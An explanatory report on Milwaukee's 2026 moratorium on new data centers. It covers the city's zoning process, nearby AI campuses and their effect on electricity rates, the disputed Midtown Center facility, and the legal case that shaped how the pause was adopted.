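# Milwaukee's Data Center Moratorium

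## What Milwaukee decided, and how the city controls land use

On October 13, 2026, the Common Council of Milwaukee, Wisconsin, the city's 15-member elected legislature, voted 13 to 0 for a moratorium, or temporary halt, on new data centers anywhere in the city. A data center is a building, or part of one, that mainly houses computers and network equipment for storing, processing or transmitting data. The moratorium ends after one year or when the council adopts permanent zoning rules for data centers, whichever comes first. Jannene (2026), in *Council Unanimously Approves Data Center Moratorium*, a report for the local news site Urban Milwaukee, added that state law provides for a six-month extension and that the moratorium applies to facilities of any size. The other two council members, Robert Bauman and JoCasta Zamarripa, had excused absences. Mayor Cavalier Johnson supported the measure.

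The vote completed a push that Alderwoman Marina Dimitrijevic announced on July 24 in an interview for Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Will Pursue Data Center Moratorium*. She had been working on permanent rules since the year before and had hoped to pass them without a moratorium. When public notice requirements delayed those rules until October at the earliest, she added the moratorium as a "backup plan" to keep developers from submitting proposals before the rules were in place. Even during the moratorium, a developer can ask the council for zoning tailored to a single site.

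### From a server room to a campus

A data center holds rows of racks filled with servers, computers that run software and store data for people elsewhere. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the building needs cooling day and night. Some cooling systems evaporate water to remove the heat, while others recirculate fluid in a closed loop. Operators also install backup generators, usually diesel, because their customers expect service to continue during a power outage.

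Milwaukee's ordinance defines a data center as a single land use that includes the computers, offices, air handlers, generators, fuel storage, water cooling and utility facilities, according to Jannene (2026) in *Milwaukee’s Data Center Moratorium Heads To First Public Hearing*. This broad definition is sensible because neighbors are far more likely to hear a fan or a generator than a server. Even the developer of a small computing facility at Midtown Center, a shopping center in the city, had to address equipment noise. A filing quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *Ald. Mark Chambers Attempts To Set Record Straight About Midtown ‘Data Center’* said that the generators and cooling units would be behind the building, and that the cooling units would be about as loud as ordinary commercial air conditioning.

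Several small data centers already operate in Milwaukee. One of them, Data Holdings on West Highland Boulevard, belongs to the Forest County Potawatomi Community, a tribal nation. It is a colocation business, where customers rent space, power and cooling in a shared building and bring their own computing equipment. Jannene (2026), in *Potawatomi Plans to Test Milwaukee’s Data Center Moratorium*, reported that it opened in 2013 and has 46,000 square feet of floor area, or about one acre. Its general manager, Ryan Brooks, said that it has about 80 customers and that its closed-loop system consumes no water for cooling.

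A hyperscale data center is a very large campus, often for AI or cloud computing, though legal definitions vary by place. Vantage Data Centers is building one for OpenAI and Oracle on 672 acres in Port Washington, north of Milwaukee, according to The Business News' *‘Purely a proactive approach’* (2026). That site is about 270 times as large as the 2.46-acre Potawatomi property.

Floor area is only a rough guide to how much power a data center draws from the electrical grid. That demand is usually measured in megawatts. One megawatt, drawn continuously, matches the average use of roughly 800 American homes. A colocation building the size of Data Holdings typically draws a few megawatts, while a hyperscale AI campus can draw hundreds, and some plans exceed a thousand. Savannah, Georgia, set the threshold for "large-scale" at 10 megawatts in its own moratorium ordinance. Racks built for AI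 also draw several times the power of ordinary ones, so two buildings that a rule based only on square feet would treat alike can differ greatly in electricity use and heat.

Tanya Fonseca, planning manager at the Department of City Development, does not expect data center campuses as large as Port Washington's in Milwaukee, because the city has too little open land. If she is right, the council will mainly have to deal with smaller facilities, such as colocation businesses like Data Holdings or the 19,000-square-foot, AI-focused facility once planned for Midtown Center.

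### Districts, uses and special permission

Zoning is local law that determines which activities are allowed on which land. The City of Milwaukee's *Zoning Information* page explains that the city's zoning consists of a text and a map. The map places every property in a district, and the text lists uses and sets building design standards for each district. The City of Milwaukee's *DCD Quick Link to the Milwaukee Zoning Code of Ordinances* groups the districts into residential, commercial, downtown, industrial and special ones. The industrial group runs from districts for offices and light industry up to Industrial Heavy, where the draft permanent rules would confine data centers.

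A "use" is an activity, such as a bakery, a bank or a steel mill. The code has tables with a row for each use and a column for each district, and the letter in each cell shows whether the district allows that use. Y marks a permitted use, which an owner may start as of right, without a hearing, if the project meets the general standards. L marks a limited use, which is allowed if the owner meets a list of written conditions; an owner who can't meet them must usually apply for special permission. S marks a special use, which always needs that permission, and N marks a prohibited use. In an older draft of the industrial table, the City of Milwaukee marked single-family houses N in every industrial district except the mixed one, where it marked them L.

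Special uses go to the Board of Zoning Appeals. The City of Milwaukee's *Special Use Appeals* page has the code's definition: a use "generally acceptable in a particular zoning district" whose characteristics nevertheless call for a decision case by case. The applicant must show in writing that the project will

- protect public health, safety and welfare;
- not substantially impair the use, value or enjoyment of other property in the neighborhood;
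- provide safe access for vehicles and pedestrians;
- fit the city's comprehensive plan.

The board can approve, approve with conditions, or refuse. A cluster of similar establishments nearby may count against an applicant on either of the first two points.

The tables deal mainly with principal uses. A principal use is the main purpose of a property, and an accessory use supports it. An insurance company's server room is accessory to its offices, but the same servers in a building of their own would be the principal use. Milwaukee's pause applies only to data centers that are a principal use. Without this distinction, the pause would also have covered the computer rooms of hospitals, universities and banks.

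For projects that fit no district well, the city can create a detailed planned development, which is zoning for one site and one set of plans. An owner in an ordinary district may build anything that the list and the standards allow, but a detailed planned development fixes the building design and site plan in advance, and later changes need further approval. According to the City of Milwaukee's *Planned Development Districts* page, the process takes three to three and a half months, with public hearings before the City Plan Commission and the council's zoning committee and then a vote of the full council. The appeals board decides on a special use by applying its four criteria, whereas a planned development is a change in the law that elected members can turn down. The council left this route open during the pause.

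### A use with no name

Milwaukee's current zoning ordinance, codified in 2001, did not define data centers until the pause. This omission neither banned data centers nor clearly allowed them, so officials had to fit each proposal into the closest existing category. The Development Center of the Department of Neighborhood Services, which checks projects against the code, is responsible for this.

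Several categories in Milwaukee's zoning code could have covered a data center. The City of Milwaukee's *Instruction Sheet Additions to Milwaukee Code of Ordinances Volume 2* (2024), a set of replacement pages for the code, lists firms that provide data management among its examples of a "general office." "Research and development" covers the controlled production of high-technology electronic products. "Light manufacturing" includes indoor industrial services with few effects beyond the property line, but a business whose noise is evident outside its walls counts as heavy manufacturing. Each category has its own row in the use tables, so the category officials choose can determine whether a project needs a public hearing. The definitions of light manufacturing and research and development don't limit water consumption or electrical load, which are what people most often ask about with data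 centers.

Because Milwaukee's code did not define data centers, applicants also had no standard term to use. The *Deviation Narrative* (2026), a filing for the vacant Walmart at Midtown Center, described the project's computing component as "Data Processing/Computer Services/Computational Research". Opponents called it a data center, but neither name had legal force. Madison, the state capital, had a similar problem. It had long handled such businesses as "telecommunications centers", a category that the city's *Temporary Data Center Moratorium and Proposed Restrictions* page describes as outdated.

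Jannene (2026) reported in *Milwaukee's Data Center Moratorium Takes Key Step Forward* that Dimitrijevic told the zoning committee the industry would be "basically unregulated" without action. That is slightly overstated, because the city's noise limits already applied to everyone, as the Midtown filing acknowledged. Her other complaint, that there would be "very little public process", is more accurate, since a project that officials class as a permitted use needs no hearing. A new zoning rule also may not apply to an application already on file, which Urban Milwaukee gave as one reason the proposed permanent rules would not have covered the Midtown facility. A city that notices a gap in its code only when the first large application arrives may therefore be too late to regulate that project.

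### Who does what

Council members and planners at the Department of City Development often start changes to the text of the zoning code, according to the City of Milwaukee's *Zoning Map Change* page. The department's planners also prepare plans, develop zoning tools and staff several city boards. Dimitrijevic introduced the first draft of the permanent rules, and the department must now work out the final framework. The City Attorney's Office has no vote, but its advice shaped both measures. It concluded that the revised permanent rules needed new public notice and that the pause had to go through the full zoning review.

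That review begins with the Zoning Code Technical Committee, a small advisory body whose endorsement allowed the pause to move on to the City Plan Commission. The commission, an appointed body that exists under state statute, is responsible for master planning. It also advises the council on subjects including zoning map changes and revisions of the zoning ordinance, according to the City of Milwaukee's *City Plan Commission* page. It holds a public hearing, votes on a recommendation and passes the file to a council committee. Land use files go to the Zoning, Neighborhoods and Development Committee (the "zoning committee"), a group of alders who review them before the full council does.

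Only the Common Council can enact a zoning ordinance, which then goes to the mayor to sign or veto. All steps before the council's vote are advisory, so the rules for developers had not yet changed when the plan commission endorsed the pause in September and the zoning committee backed it in early October.

### Two files, one subject

The council gives each piece of legislation a file number, and it has two files on data centers, one for the pause and one for the permanent rules. News reports often conflate them, which is understandable because Dimitrijevic is the lead sponsor of both, both go through the same bodies, and she described them to colleagues as "two complementary pieces of legislation". The City of Milwaukee's *Zoning Code Technical Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026) gives the official title of the pause, and its *City Plan Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026) gives that of the permanent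 rules.

| | File 251924: the pause | File 260142: the permanent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, as worded in the official title | "a temporary pause in the establishment and development of data centers" | "the building of data centers" |
| Purpose | Stop most new projects and expansions for a limited time | Settle where data centers may go, and which approvals they need |
| Status on December 6, 2026 | Adopted October 13, 2026; lasts one year at most unless extended | Draft, with no reported council vote |

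The two files would have treated the Midtown Center case differently. The draft permanent rules would have largely exempted a 19,000-square-foot facility because of its size, while the pause would have covered it.

The pause also adds the first definition of a data center to the zoning code, which is a small part of what the permanent rules will do. It ends early only once the code both defines and regulates data centers, and the code does not yet regulate them. *Commission Endorses Milwaukee Data Center Moratorium After Fiery Hearing* (Jannene, 2026) reported at the end of September that the draft rules had still not had a public hearing, and that Fonseca called the pause a "stopgap". The rules were still a draft on November 9, when the Potawatomi application to expand Data Holdings became the first known attempt to use the planned-development route. The plan commission canceled its meeting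 that day and scheduled another for November 30. No report of a vote on file 260142 had appeared by December 6. Fonseca had told the zoning committee in October that the city was "in a good place" to have rules within the year, and that it would seek the six extra months only if "absolutely necessary".

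## Why the council wanted rules: nearby campuses, electricity bills and the Midtown dispute

When the council began working on its rules, two hyperscale data center campuses were under construction nearby, one south of Milwaukee and one north of it, but nobody had proposed one in the city itself. Both campuses would buy electricity from We Energies, which also serves Milwaukee, so city residents could end up helping to pay for projects on which their council had no vote. Then, in May 2026, a dispute broke out inside the city over a much smaller computing facility that a developer wanted to put in the back of an empty Walmart.

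### The campuses south and north of the city

Microsoft's campus is in Mount Pleasant, a village in Racine County. Microsoft (2026) announced on June 23 that its first facility there, Fairwater, was fully operational, with nearly 550 people working at it full time. The site covers 315 acres and has three buildings totaling 1.2 million square feet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces 'world's most powerful' AI data center*. Microsoft is building a second facility next door and expects to finish it in 2028.

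Microsoft plans a much larger expansion. Casey (2026) reported in *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* that the village board approved a site plan in January for nine more data centers totaling just over 5.2 million square feet. In October Microsoft amended the plan to seven buildings totaling more than 5.8 million square feet, and the village's plan commission unanimously approved the change with more than a dozen conditions. One commissioner asked for a condition on noise protection; residents had sued Microsoft over noise in July, within weeks of the opening announcement. The company also plans a data center on about 240 acres in Kenosha, eight miles from the campus. Wisconsin Public Radio (WPR, 2026) reported in June that the Mount Pleasant board had approved up to 15 data centers.

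Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026), a profile that the research group compiled from satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements, put the power of the campus's computing equipment at 369 megawatts in July 2026, not counting cooling. Epoch AI expects that figure to double to 737 megawatts when the second facility opens, which it expects in early 2027, well before Microsoft's own date. It expects the figure to reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, but this estimate is rough because it assumes a two-year construction time and uses a nine-building plan that Microsoft has since changed.

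The utility's forecast is on a similar scale. In October 2025, executives of We Energies' parent company, WEC Energy Group, told investors that they expected electric demand to grow by 3,400 megawatts between 2026 and 2030. About 2,100 megawatts of the growth would come from development south of Milwaukee, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. That leaves about 1,300 megawatts for the rest of the company's territory, including Port Washington.

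Port Washington is a small city on Lake Michigan, north of Milwaukee. The developer that started its data center project, Cloverleaf Infrastructure, buys sites and arranges power for them but does not build data centers. In early 2025 the city's council approved an agreement letting the city annex 1,900 acres from the surrounding town, according to WPR's *Port Washington council OKs annexation deal for data center*. Cloverleaf needed the agreement before it could pitch the site to companies such as Google or Meta, so the council voted before anyone knew who would operate the data center. One resident of the site objected that "Cloverleaf can promise the moon before they turn around and sell it". A Cloverleaf representative had told the council that new data centers often use up to 350 megawatts. By WPR's comparison, that is enough for 280,000 households, more than the 231,000 in the city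 of Milwaukee.

The operators became public on October 22, 2025, when OpenAI, Oracle and Vantage Data Centers announced their plan for the site (Schwartz, 2025). Vantage is now building the $15 billion campus for the other two companies on 672 acres of the site. *Port Washington residents get first look inside Wisconsin's $15-billion Vantage data center* (Campos, 2026) reported that residents first saw inside in September 2026. The companies planned to start operating in the second half of 2027, but that may slip because regulators had not yet approved the power infrastructure that would connect the site, according to *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026), a summary of The Register's reporting by the Russian trade site ServerNews.

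In both places, local officials made the decisions about land: a village board in one, and a city council and a town board in the other. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin, which regulates utilities, has no say in those decisions. It sets the terms on which utilities sell power, but it "does not grant permits to construct or operate data centers", as it explained in *PSC Overhauls We Energies' Data Center Tariff* (2026). A municipality that wants to decide where a data center may go therefore has to rely mostly on its own zoning, and Milwaukee's code did not yet define data centers.

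### Why a few customers require new power plants

A utility needs enough generating capacity to meet its customers' highest combined demand, because storing electricity in bulk is expensive. It also has to serve the customers who set up in its territory, including data centers. When one customer asks for as much power as a city uses, the existing plants cannot supply it, so the utility has to build or buy more capacity.

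Summer Strand, who chairs the commission, said the two campuses together will probably need a volume of electricity "comparable to a mid-sized metro area", as quoted in The Monroe Times' *Wis. regulators*. The commission's written decision put the increase at "half or more" of the utility's existing system within five years, according to a filing by Clean Wisconsin (2026), an environmental group that took part in the case. Wisconsin Public Radio's *State Regulators Change We Energies' Data Center Rates to Protect Customers* (2026) gives a higher figure, reporting that the campuses could double We Energies' energy demand by 2030. Both figures may be right, because data centers run day and night, while homes and offices use much less power at 3 a.m. than on a hot afternoon. A customer that raises peak demand by half can therefore raise the total energy sold by well over half.

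We Energies is preparing to spend $19.3 billion on new generation over five years, WPR reported from testimony in the case. A utility pays for a plant up front, then recovers the cost through its rates over decades, along with a profit for shareholders. This works well when demand grows slowly across hundreds of thousands of customers, because losing any one of them matters little. It is much riskier when a utility builds a billion-dollar plant for one campus. If that campus uses half the power its owner forecast, or closes after eight years, the utility has to recover the rest of the plant's cost from its other customers.

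People also have reason to be wary of a utility's forecasts, because its shareholders earn more when it builds more, and its customers bear part of the loss if it builds too much. Schwartz reported that WEC raised its capital spending plan by $8.5 billion on October 30, 2025, eight days after the Port Washington announcement. WEC's forecast may well be sound, since one campus is already running and the other is under construction.

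### What We Energies proposed, and why the council objected

In March 2025 We Energies asked the commission to approve a separate tariff, a schedule of rates and conditions, for its largest customers. The utility argued that without one, data centers would pay the same rates as an ordinary factory and leave existing customers to cover too much of the cost of new power plants. Richard Stasik, the company's vice president for regulatory affairs, testified that the proposal would save other customers $1.5 billion compared with those rates, according to The Monroe Times.

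Most of the argument was about the "capacity-only" payment option, under which a data center could pay for three-quarters of a new generator instead of all of it. Other customers would pay for the remaining quarter and for the fuel. In return, they would receive the revenue when the utility sold surplus power to the regional grid at times of high demand.

If a plant cost $1 billion, about the scale of the gas plant We Energies has proposed in the town of Paris, the data center would pay $750 million under the capacity-only option and other customers would pay $250 million. Those customers would gain only if the sales revenue over the plant's life exceeded $250 million plus the fuel bill. That could happen, and the utility presented the option as a benefit to its regular customers. But it would have made households investors in the wholesale power market, without asking them, for the sake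 of a customer that could afford the whole plant.

On March 3, 2026, Milwaukee's Common Council voted unanimously for a resolution by Dimitrijevic that opposed the proposal and demanded that data centers pay 100 percent of the cost of serving them. Jannene (2026) reported her reasons in *Council Opposes We Energies Data Center Plan*. She expected that some of the planned data centers would never open and that We Energies would build much of the infrastructure anyway. She also expected other developers to design their projects to fall just below the tariff's threshold, which was 500 megawatts in the original application. We Energies had by then offered to lower the threshold to 250 megawatts, but the tariff would have been optional for companies.

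One of the commission's own utility auditors had given testimony that supported her first worry. The auditor said other customers could still be paying for plants and fuel if data centers used less power than expected, ended their service early or left the state, according to the press release *Council adopts legislation in opposition to We Energies' 75/25 plan* (Dimitrijevic, 2026). Tom Content, director of the Citizens Utility Board, which represents ratepayers, had told the commission that the plan contained "loopholes".

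Electricity bills were already a source of frustration in Milwaukee. Dimitrijevic listed increases of 9.2, 2.3, 6.9 and 3.3 percent for 2023 through 2026, which compound to about 23 percent. Her press release also cited a 2021 report by the Milwaukee organization Data You Can Use, which found that many of the city's low-income households spent 15 to 20 percent of their income on energy, against a national median of about 3 percent. Most of the increases came before either campus had drawn any power, so these figures explain the council's mood better than they support its case. Some members also had broader aims. Alderman Alex Brower, who favors a publicly owned electric utility, called both We Energies and AI "completely out of control".

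We Energies defended its plan as fair and transparent. Its spokesperson, Brendan Conway, said that data centers would "pay their own way" for power, plants and equipment under binding agreements. That was a reasonable description for a customer that chose to fund a whole generator, but it is hard to reconcile with the capacity-only option, under which other customers would have paid for a quarter of the plant.

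On the day of the vote, Dimitrijevic also introduced legislation to pause large-scale data centers in the city, more than four months before she announced her renewed push in July. The resolution was a request for a rate change from a state commission, which did not need the council's consent. The pause would use the city's own zoning power, but it would not lower the cost of power plants for Mount Pleasant or Port Washington.

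### What the state commission decided

The three members of the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin ruled on April 24, 2026, after more than six hours of discussion. They had received over 2,000 public comments, most of which opposed the original plan, by the Sierra Club's count. They unanimously approved the tariff but changed most of the terms that critics had attacked, according to the commission.

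| Term | We Energies' proposal | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | 500 megawatts and up; later 250, with participation optional | Over 100 megawatts, with participation mandatory |
| Minimum contract | 10 years | 15 years |
| Share of the cost of new plants | 100%, or 75% under the capacity-only option | 100%, plus fuel |
| Financial guarantees | Utility could waive them | Mandatory for customers with a credit rating below A- |

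Each change addresses one way costs could reach other customers. The longer contract gives the utility more time to collect from a data center before the data center can leave. The lower threshold makes it harder to avoid the tariff by building slightly smaller. Every customer above the threshold must also "subscribe" to enough generating capacity to cover its own peak demand. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, Strand thought letting data centers pay for only part of a plant exposed everyone else to considerable risk. The council's own complaint was similar.

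The council had therefore got its main demand within eight weeks, although the commission's account does not credit Milwaukee in particular. The commissioners also accepted an important part of the utility's argument. Strand said rejecting the tariff outright would have harmed existing customers, because the ordinary rates lack these protections. The council's resolution fit that view, since Dimitrijevic had objected to the plan "unless it is substantially altered".

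The next dispute was over financial guarantees. A contract protects other customers only if the company that signed it can pay, so the commission required a cash deposit or a letter of credit from customers with weaker credit. Oracle's BBB rating was investment grade but below the threshold, so its subsidiary in Port Washington would have to put up more than $100 million a year, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin regulators refuse to loosen data center credit rules* (2026). In June, We Energies, Vantage and Cloverleaf asked the commission to exempt investment-grade companies. We Energies argued that Oracle would have to lose tens of billions of dollars in value before anyone else suffered a loss.

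Clean Wisconsin answered that Oracle's shares had just lost up to $72 billion in value in one day, and that the company had spent $23.7 billion more cash than it took in during its last fiscal year. A fall in the share price is weak evidence that a company will default on its power bill. The cash figure is stronger evidence, because Oracle was borrowing to build data centers that had yet to earn much of the money back. The commission let the petition lapse, and it was deemed denied by law on July 10, according to Clean Wisconsin's *State rejects petition to reopen AI data center tariff case* (2026). Oracle had already sued in Ozaukee County Circuit Court on June 19, arguing that the commission had exceeded its authority and lacked sufficient evidence for the rule.

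Transmission is a larger gap. New campuses need high-voltage lines as well as power plants, and a separate company, American Transmission Company, builds most of those lines in eastern Wisconsin. Federal regulators control how it divides the cost. Commissioner Marcus Hawkins estimated that We Energies' existing customers would probably pay $63 million by 2027 for lines that serve data centers, and nearly $100 million by 2028, according to The Monroe Times. The state commission could only set a minimum transmission payment for data centers, based on their projected demand, which one commissioner called a "temporary stopgap measure". So We Energies' claim after the ruling that "no costs to serve data centers" would shift to other customers was too strong.

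Household bills are rising in any case. In April, We Energies filed for a two-year rate increase, partly to pay for generation that would support data centers. The Monroe Times put the requested increase at 9.2 percent. In November the commission approved a smaller increase and limited the utility's profits on cost overruns (Kiefer, 2026, *We Energies customers face another rate hike*). It is hard to say how much of the increase is due to data centers. The utility projected that data centers would cover $5 billion of the cost of new generation in 2027 and 2028.

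City planners do not expect any data center in Milwaukee to reach the 100-megawatt threshold, so those the council is likely to see would pay ordinary rates and be too small to require a new power plant on their own. The dispute over rates gave the council good reason to distrust assurances about large campuses, but it did not help the council decide what to do with a facility of 5 or 10 megawatts, the size of the project at Midtown Center.

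### A computing facility in an empty Walmart

The 160,000-square-foot Walmart at 5825 West Hope Avenue, on Milwaukee's northwest side, closed in 2016. In 2023, a Missouri company, Affordable Family Storage, proposed turning the building into self-storage units. The City Plan Commission rejected the proposal at the request of the local alderman, Mark Chambers Jr., and the Department of City Development.

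The company came back in 2026 with a better offer. It would keep the rear of the building for storage and lease the front 51,000 square feet to the city for $1, for use by a new library and another community tenant. A second developer, Gorman & Company, would build 200 affordable apartments on the unused parking lot. Chambers and the department supported this version. Late in the negotiations, the storage company added a 19,000-square-foot computing facility at the back to the plan, and Chambers later said the timing had frustrated him. Jannene (2026) traced the deal in *6-Hour Showdown Over Midtown Walmart Ends In No Decision*.

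Money was probably the reason for the addition. Addison Lathers, who covers real estate for the Milwaukee Business Journal, said in WUWM's *City tables decision on Midtown Center development, July deadline looms* (2026) that few businesses want a former Walmart. Storage and data processing can work there because they need little foot traffic. Income from the back of the building would make it possible to give away the front for a dollar. Chambers made the same case to the plan commission, calling the two uses a compromise needed to fund the housing and the library.

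Press coverage in May prompted a wave of opposition on social media, centered on whether the facility was a data center. The commission canceled its hearing that month, and many opponents attended the three open houses that followed. Trent Overhue, a co-owner of the storage company, called the facility an "edge site", a small computing location close to its users, and said its tenants would probably be medical research firms with patient data to protect. The facility would have been a data center under the definition the city has since adopted, because its main purpose was housing computers. Lathers avoided the label and compared the facility with existing sites in Milwaukee, including one at the Milwaukee School of Engineering that is 70 feet from apartments.

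### The developer's figures

Overhue described a computing load of about 7 megawatts and a cooling load of about 2, for a total of 9 to 10. He also said that the company would support this load by expanding the building's electrical service from about 3 megawatts to 7, which would not be enough. The figures would be consistent if the company meant to add 7 megawatts to the existing 3, but Jannene does not report that. The City of Milwaukee's *City Plan Commission Meeting Minutes* (2026) for the June 29 hearing contain no megawatt figure, only a remark by Lafayette Crump, the commissioner of city development, that the facility would use "minimal water or power".

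Overhue put water use at less than five gallons a day because the cooling system would be a closed loop. That is far below what one household uses, so "minimal" is a fair description. A private operator would take away any discharge, so none would enter the sewers.

It is much less apt for the power demand. Ten megawatts is about the average use of 8,000 homes. WUWM broadcast the claim that the facility would need about as much power as the old Walmart had, but by Overhue's own numbers it would have drawn roughly three times what the building's existing service could deliver. The computers would have sat in a room of less than 10,000 square feet and used at least 700 watts per square foot, which is far more than an ordinary server room needs and more typical of AI equipment.

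The facility's computing load would still have been only about one-fiftieth of what Epoch AI estimates for the hyperscale campus in Mount Pleasant today. Overhue said that We Energies had enough power available, and WUWM reported that the project needed no substation upgrade. If that is correct, there was little reason to fear that this one building would raise electricity bills. Opponents often argued from what they had heard about Port Washington and Mount Pleasant, while supporters tended to treat the building's small floor area as proof of a small load.

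### The hearing of June 29

The plan commission took up the project on the afternoon of June 29 and was still considering it six and a half hours later. Tanya Fonseca, the department's planning manager, spent more than half an hour on the safeguards her staff had drafted. The developer would have to supply engineering reports on sound, water and energy. It could not proceed with its plans until Gorman had the land for the apartments and the city had its lease. The backup generators would go indoors, at the city's request. Fonseca said these conditions were stricter than those in the draft permanent rules.

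Public testimony lasted more than three hours. The City of Milwaukee counted 39 speakers against the proposal and 6 in favor. Many of the opponents belonged to the Party for Socialism and Liberation, and others came from the Democratic Socialists of America and from neighborhood groups in Sherman Park and Metcalfe Park. The count reflects how well the opposition had organized and is a poor guide to what the neighborhood as a whole thought. It also combines people who objected for different reasons. Alderwoman Sharlen Moore, for example, objected mainly because the new library would replace one in her district.

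The opponents' concerns about water are hard to justify if the figure of five gallons a day was right. Noise was a more reasonable worry. Alderman Peter Burgelis asked what the city would do if the facility failed its sound study, and Fonseca answered that the Department of Neighborhood Services would withhold permits, including the occupancy permit. An official from that department added that it could also issue orders, go to court or revoke permits. These powers were a real safeguard, though a stronger one before the facility opened than after.

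Opponents also said the project targeted a Black, Brown and low-income area for the profit of an out-of-state owner while creating few local jobs. Overhue told the commission that staff would be on site around the clock, but the minutes do not include a job count. Supporters replied that the shopping center had lost its largest store a decade earlier and that the project would end the blight.

The hardest objection to answer was that the commissioners did not know which company would run the computers, because it had a non-disclosure agreement. Opponents pointed out that the developer's side had sometimes mentioned defense work and at other times biomedical research. Nearly every assurance about the facility, including those about its noise and purpose, depended on an operator whom nobody at the hearing could question. Port Washington's council had been in a similar position when it voted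 on annexation before Cloverleaf had found a buyer.

The commissioners tried to get around this by looking at what the developer had already built. Willie Smith moved to approve the project with the department's 12 conditions and several more, including an independent study of the company's similar facilities, the nearest of which was in Springfield, Missouri. Crump said his department had no budget for such a study and was not sure how to judge success or failure, but he agreed to try. Nobody seconded the motion. Smith then moved to postpone the matter for a third-party review. Allyson Nemec supported him, but the motion failed 2 to 4, with one abstention. The commission then voted 7 to 0 to hold the file for a later meeting, without asking the developer for anything.

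### How the computing facility came out of the deal

Delay threatened the project because Gorman's financing depended on state low-income housing tax credits, and it had to start construction by July 31 to keep them. An extension was possible, but Crump said it would cost the company tens of thousands of dollars. The housing itself was hardly controversial, and the commission had approved it in April. By tying it to the data center, the developer had given the commissioners a strong reason to approve both. Many in the audience resented this, and one sign at the hearing read "Housing and Libraries without data centers".

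The developer removed the computing facility in revised plans dated July 1, two days after the hearing. On July 20 the commission voted 6 to 0 to approve the storage units, according to the City of Milwaukee's *City Plan Commission Meeting Minutes* (2026). It attached two conditions. The storage company would get no alteration or occupancy permits until Gorman's ownership group had the land and Gorman had applied for its construction permits. The company also needed a binding lease or lease option for the front of the building, with the city or another community tenant, or with shops if those tenants lost interest.

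The developer dropped the computing facility almost at once and kept the rest of the deal, which weakens the claim that the library and the apartments depended on it. The storage units alone may have been able to cover the cost, or the company may have accepted a lower profit to avoid losing the whole deal. Chambers, who had defended the original plan, supported the smaller one and complained again about misinformation.

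The city was able to stop this facility, or at least stall it until the developer gave up, because of its location. Midtown Center has a development incentive zone, an extra layer of zoning with performance standards that did not allow storage or data processing. The developer therefore needed a deviation, on which the plan commission has the final vote. On a site without such a zone, officials could have classed the facility as a permitted use without a hearing.

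Even with a hearing, the city had little basis for judging the project because the zoning code had no standard for a data center's power demand or water use. Planners wrote conditions for this one building, and commissioners added to them during a heated meeting a month before a financing deadline. The dispute also exposed a weakness in the pause that Dimitrijevic had introduced in March for "large-scale" data centers. The Midtown project, at 19,000 square feet in the back of a store, hardly fit that description.

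Opponents at the June hearing had asked for a 24-month moratorium. Chambers told them that City Attorney Evan Goyke had advised the council it could not impose one. On July 24, four days after the commission approved the storage units, Dimitrijevic announced that she would pursue a moratorium after all.

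## Finding a lawful route and passing the ordinance

Between the Midtown hearing on June 29 and Dimitrijevic's announcement on July 24, the council's question changed from whether Milwaukee could pause data centers to how it could do so lawfully. The city had done something similar in 2023, when it stopped new vape shops from opening while officials drafted permanent zoning rules for them. Urban Milwaukee described that moratorium as simpler than the one the council now wanted, and reported that changes in case law had since left the simpler method open to a legal challenge. The data center pause therefore had to go through the full procedure for changing the zoning code, which took 81 days from the announcement to the final vote.

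A court can void an ordinance that a city passed improperly, however good the city's reasons were. A developer who wanted to build during the pause would probably look for such a mistake first.

### The City Attorney's advice in June and July

According to Chambers, City Attorney Goyke's advice in June ruled out a moratorium. Less than a month later, Goyke's office advised that a moratorium had to go through the city's zoning review, which implies that the council could impose one. The press reports do not quote either piece of advice, and Chambers' summary is the only source for the June advice.

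The advice was probably the same both times. If Goyke told the alders that they could not stop data centers the way they had stopped vape shops, one of them could easily have summarized this as meaning that no moratorium was possible. The pause had been pending since March, and nobody withdrew it after the June hearing. The City of Milwaukee's minutes of that hearing also list "exploration of a moratorium" among the topics discussed, so some people in the room still thought one was possible. When the City Attorney's concerns came up again on July 28, they were about a missing public hearing, which the council could still hold.

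Another possible explanation is the length of the moratorium. Opponents had asked for 24 months, and the only Wisconsin statute specifically about development moratoria allows at most 18, so Goyke may have meant that the council could not impose the moratorium they wanted. His office may also have changed its mind in July. Dimitrijevic told her colleagues in an email that she "had no choice given legal feedback to pursue both" the pause and the permanent rules. Her email confirms that legal advice shaped her plan, but it does not show what the advice had been in June.

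### The ruling that probably closed the simpler route

Urban Milwaukee did not name the case law, and the city's agendas do not list it. The best candidate is *Wildwood Estate, LLC v. Village of Summit*, a Wisconsin Court of Appeals decision of July 9, 2025, about vacation rentals. This is an inference, based on the fact that the decision came after the vape shop moratorium and before the data center one, and deals with the same legal problem.

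In August 2019 the board of Summit, a village in Waukesha County, west of Milwaukee, banned the rental of homes for six days or fewer. It put the ban among the village's business regulations and passed it as an ordinary ordinance. The village president had asked whether the board needed a public hearing, and the village's attorney answered that it did not, "unless it is put into the Zoning Code". Wildwood Estate, a company that rented out a house in Summit, mostly for less than a week at a time, sued in 2021.

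The village defended the ban as an exercise of its police power, the general authority of governments to protect public health, safety and welfare. Zoning is one use of that power, but the legislature requires extra steps for it because zoning restricts what owners may do with their property. The court therefore had to decide whether the ban was really a zoning ordinance. Wisconsin courts have no single test for this. They consider six features that zoning ordinances usually have:

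- They divide a community into districts.
- Within the districts, they allow some uses as of right and prohibit others.
- They control where a use takes place, as opposed to how.
- They try to cover every possible use of land in general terms.
- They decide in advance what owners may do, instead of case by case.
- They let owners continue uses that were lawful before the change.

Summit's ban prohibited a single use in advance and everywhere in the village, although it created no districts. The court found it "very significant" that Wildwood's rentals had been lawful until the ban. It gave little weight to the ordinance's statement of purpose, which it considered self-serving, and looked at how the village had acted. The board had modeled the ordinance on another village's zoning ordinance and put its planner in charge because rentals were "a land use issue". The ordinance was void because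 the village had not consulted its plan commission, published the required notice or held a hearing. The village also had to pay about $55,000 of Wildwood's legal fees and costs.

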